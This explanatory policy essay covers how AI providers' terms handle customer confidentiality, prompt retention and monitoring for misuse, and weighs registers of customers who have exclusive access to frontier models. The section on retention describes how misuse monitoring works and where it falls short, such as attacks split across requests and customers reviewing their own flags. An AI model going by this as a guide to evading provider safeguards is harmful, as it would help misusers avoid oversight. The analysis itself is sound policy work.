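Anthropic's current terms treat everything a business customer submits, and every reply, as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may not train models on it, and may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need it. But Anthropic may use the customer's name and logo in public unless the customer opts out. An earlier version of the terms barred either side from speaking publicly about the customer's use without the other's permission. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) allowed the company to name customers and mentioned no opt-out.

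The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement barred either party from using the other's name in marketing, or making any public statement about the relationship, without written permission. This protected customers' anonymity by default, whereas Anthropic required customers who wanted to stay anonymous to fill in a form. OpenAI updated the agreement in December 2025, according to the archive ConductAtlas (2026).

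These clauses bind the two companies but don't stop a court or regulator from demanding information. Anthropic can also ask a customer to help verify the customer's identity and use of the service. The OpenAI agreement allowed OpenAI, after cutting off a customer, to share information about abusive content when reasonably necessary to protect others from harm.

### Retention and monitoring for misuse

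A provider can look for misuse by screening each request as it arrives, by storing requests and looking for patterns across them, or both. Storing requests helps because some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

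| Service | What the provider keeps by default | How a customer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Logs that may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires | Zero data retention, with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and replies, for at least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers, on Fable only |
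| Google Cloud's Vertex AI (2025 terms) | Some prompts, for abuse monitoring, but not from customers with invoiced accounts | An opt-out, with Google's approval |

The details are in OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *Covered Models* and Google Cloud's page on abuse monitoring. Google's exemption for invoiced accounts favours large companies, which are more likely to pay by invoice. Authorised Google employees could read prompts that the company's systems flagged. For the separate Gemini API, Google promises in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* not to use paying customers' prompts to improve its products.

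Anthropic introduced its 30-day data retention rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The rule also applied to customers who used the models through a cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock service blocked requests from customers who had not turned on data sharing with the model's provider. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they could not let another company store their clients' information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the rule had also led Microsoft to restrict its own staff's use of the models.

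On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a method in which software looks for misuse across related requests without OpenAI keeping them. Either the customer stores the data, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, OpenAI receives a narrow warning signal but not the prompts or replies, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

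Two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after discussions with more than 100 business customers. According to the headline of Willing's article, Anthropic was dropping the retention rule for both Mythos and Fable. But Anthropic's November page says that while the new system rolls out, eligible customers can use Fable without retention only for their own internal business applications. The page doesn't extend this option to Mythos.

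Both systems suit a customer that is the victim of misuse. Anthropic had seen criminals steal businesses' login details and use their accounts, and an honest business would want to investigate that. Misuse by the customer itself is harder to deal with, because Anthropic lets the business decide who reviews flagged activity. If Tarnbrook were using Heron 3 to manipulate share prices under a similar arrangement, its own staff would review the evidence. The provider would still have automatic warnings and filters on each request, but these may miss market manipulation, which can look like ordinary trading research.

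OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risk. Its staff may then read any content that its classifiers flag. The notice protects customers from secret surveillance, but it also alerts anyone who is misusing the model.

Zero retention covers prompts and replies, not everything. OpenAI still collects account details, billing information and usage statistics. It therefore knows who its customers are and roughly how much they use each model, even when it can't read a word they wrote. (It also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can check them.)

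### What customers must disclose

Customers also have some disclosure duties. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A bank that builds its own customer-service chatbot on another company's model is the provider of that chatbot. Businesses that publish deepfakes must label them. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

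These notices don't have to name the model. Tarnbrook would have to give one if its European clients chatted with Heron 3, but not if it only used the model internally to choose shares.

Investors in a listed company can sometimes learn more. American securities law has no specific rule on AI contracts, but a listed company must file a report identifying the parties within four business days of signing a material agreement outside its ordinary business. If Tarnbrook were listed, it could argue that buying research tools is ordinary business for an investment firm, though that argument would weaken if most of its profits depended on Heron 3. EU law requires a listed company to publish inside information promptly, but it can delay if early publication would harm its legitimate interests and it meets certain other conditions.

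Companies often announce a partnership but keep its terms private. In January 2026, the software company ServiceNow announced a three-year deal to use OpenAI's models in its products. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) noted that the companies did not disclose the terms, although the Wall Street Journal reported that ServiceNow had committed to a certain amount of revenue.

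Most hedge funds are not listed, so they have to disclose much less to the public. An investment adviser registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe its methods of analysis in a public brochure, but it can usually do so without naming its suppliers. It may not lie about either, so staying silent about its use of AI is much safer than making false claims about it. In 2024 the SEC fined two advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

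Purchases by government customers are the most visible. US agencies publish their contract awards in an online database, with the supplier, the amount and a short description. However, agencies often buy software through resellers, and the description may not mention the model. Journalists can request the contract under the Freedom of Information Act. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers recognize that this law may require an agency to release information that Anthropic has marked confidential, but the agency must first notify Anthropic so that it can seek an exemption. EU governments also publish notices of larger contracts.

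Both systems have exceptions for national security. The American database leaves out classified contracts, the Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information, and EU countries can withhold procurement details to protect their essential security interests. A secret sale to an intelligence agency could therefore avoid procurement disclosure as well as SB 53, though a city police department would find secrecy much harder to justify.

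### Privacy and private advantage

Customers have the strongest case for privacy over the content of their requests. Prompts can contain medical records, legal advice, unpublished research and merger plans. A journalist who uses a model to analyse leaked documents needs to protect the source from the provider as well as the public. Businesses that expect outsiders to read their prompts will keep their most sensitive work off the models, as regulated firms did with Fable 5.

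Customers can also have good reasons to hide who they are. A public list of organisations with access to a powerful hacking model would show thieves whose passwords to steal. Businesses don't normally have to reveal which consultants or databases they use, and most uses of AI are no more concerning than those.

Sole access to a much better model is different, because investors who trade with Tarnbrook would lose out without knowing that it had a tool they couldn't buy. Financial markets tolerate some secret advantages. For example, investment firms buy satellite photographs of car parks to estimate shops' sales, and nobody has to tell the shops' other shareholders. But another firm can usually buy similar photographs. If Heron 3 were far ahead of every model on sale, Tarnbrook's competitors could not buy an equivalent, and Tarnbrook would have an advantage in almost every share it traded.

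A year's head start with a general-purpose model could be worth far more than advantages regulators have already objected to. Until 2013, Thomson Reuters sold some clients a closely watched survey of American consumers two seconds before its other subscribers got it, enough time for high-speed traders to buy or sell first. The company suspended the practice after New York's attorney general began investigating. The survey belonged to a university that was free to sell it, so the complaint was about unequal timing rather than theft.

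Even knowing that an unreleased model exists can be valuable. If Heron 3 could do the work of a popular accounting program, Tarnbrook could bet against the program's maker before other investors heard of the model. If Larkfield had agreed to such a trade, it would probably not be insider trading in the United States, where the offence generally depends on someone breaching a duty. The report required by SB 53 removes much of this advantage by revealing the model's existence on the day Tarnbrook gets access, although Tarnbrook could still trade between signing the contract and that day.

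An exclusive contract also gives the developer a reason to delay general release, because the customer is paying to have the model while others don't. If the developer named the customer, competitors, regulators and the customer's own clients could object, though naming the customer wouldn't itself end the delay. Competition authorities could also examine the contract if they knew about it.

Publishing the model's existence harms Tarnbrook only by reducing an unusual advantage, and it reveals nothing about Tarnbrook's clients or strategy. Publishing the firm's name is more intrusive. One compromise would be to publish the name after a delay. Large American investment managers already have to disclose many of their shareholdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, which informs the public without revealing trades as they happen. A similar rule for sole-access contracts would affect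 very few customers and would not expose their prompts.

### Customer checks and registers

Governments have considered making technology companies check their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed later that year, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model the bill covered.

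Both proposals were aimed at people who might build a dangerous model. Neither would have revealed that an American investment firm had bought access to someone else's model. Revealing such purchases would require a rule that covers access to models. The rule's effect would depend mainly on who could see the information.

The least intrusive option leaves customer vetting to the provider. Anthropic and Google already vet customers for their restricted models, and a law could set a minimum standard for those checks. This would make it harder for criminals to get access, although they could still get past an identity check with a shell company or a stolen password. It would not address Tarnbrook's use, because Larkfield already knows who Tarnbrook is.

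A confidential government register would let officials see who had exclusive or early access and check those names against suspicious trading or a series of cyberattacks. But the officials would hold valuable commercial information, and their own agencies might be customers of the same developers. An administration could also use the register to put pressure on companies it disliked. The law would need to limit who could search the register and for what purpose, require a record of every search, and forbid officials from trading on what they learned.

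A public register of AI customers would let anyone look for conflicts of interest, but it would also help attackers choose targets. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' owners, because it intruded on the owners' privacy without justification. People with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering, can still get access. A register of AI customers could use the same test, but somebody would have to decide whose interest was legitimate, and a competitor could pose as a researcher.

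A register of customers would be far more useful if it covered only frontier models that ordinary customers can't buy. A register of every API customer would be enormous, and most entries would describe people summarising emails or fixing code. Anthropic's programme for Mythos had about 200 organisations in June, so even a large restricted release would produce a manageable list. The developer could file each customer's name, dates of access and general purpose, and whether the contract was exclusive. Officials would see the whole list, while the public would see the number of customers immediately and the names of sole buyers after a delay.

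The register would still miss any sale that a developer chose not to file. Larkfield would have the same incentive to hide the Tarnbrook deal as under SB 53, so the register would need penalties linked to the contract's value. A penalty of 10% of the price would be $15 million. The rules could also require Tarnbrook to file, so that both companies would have to break the law to keep the deal secret.
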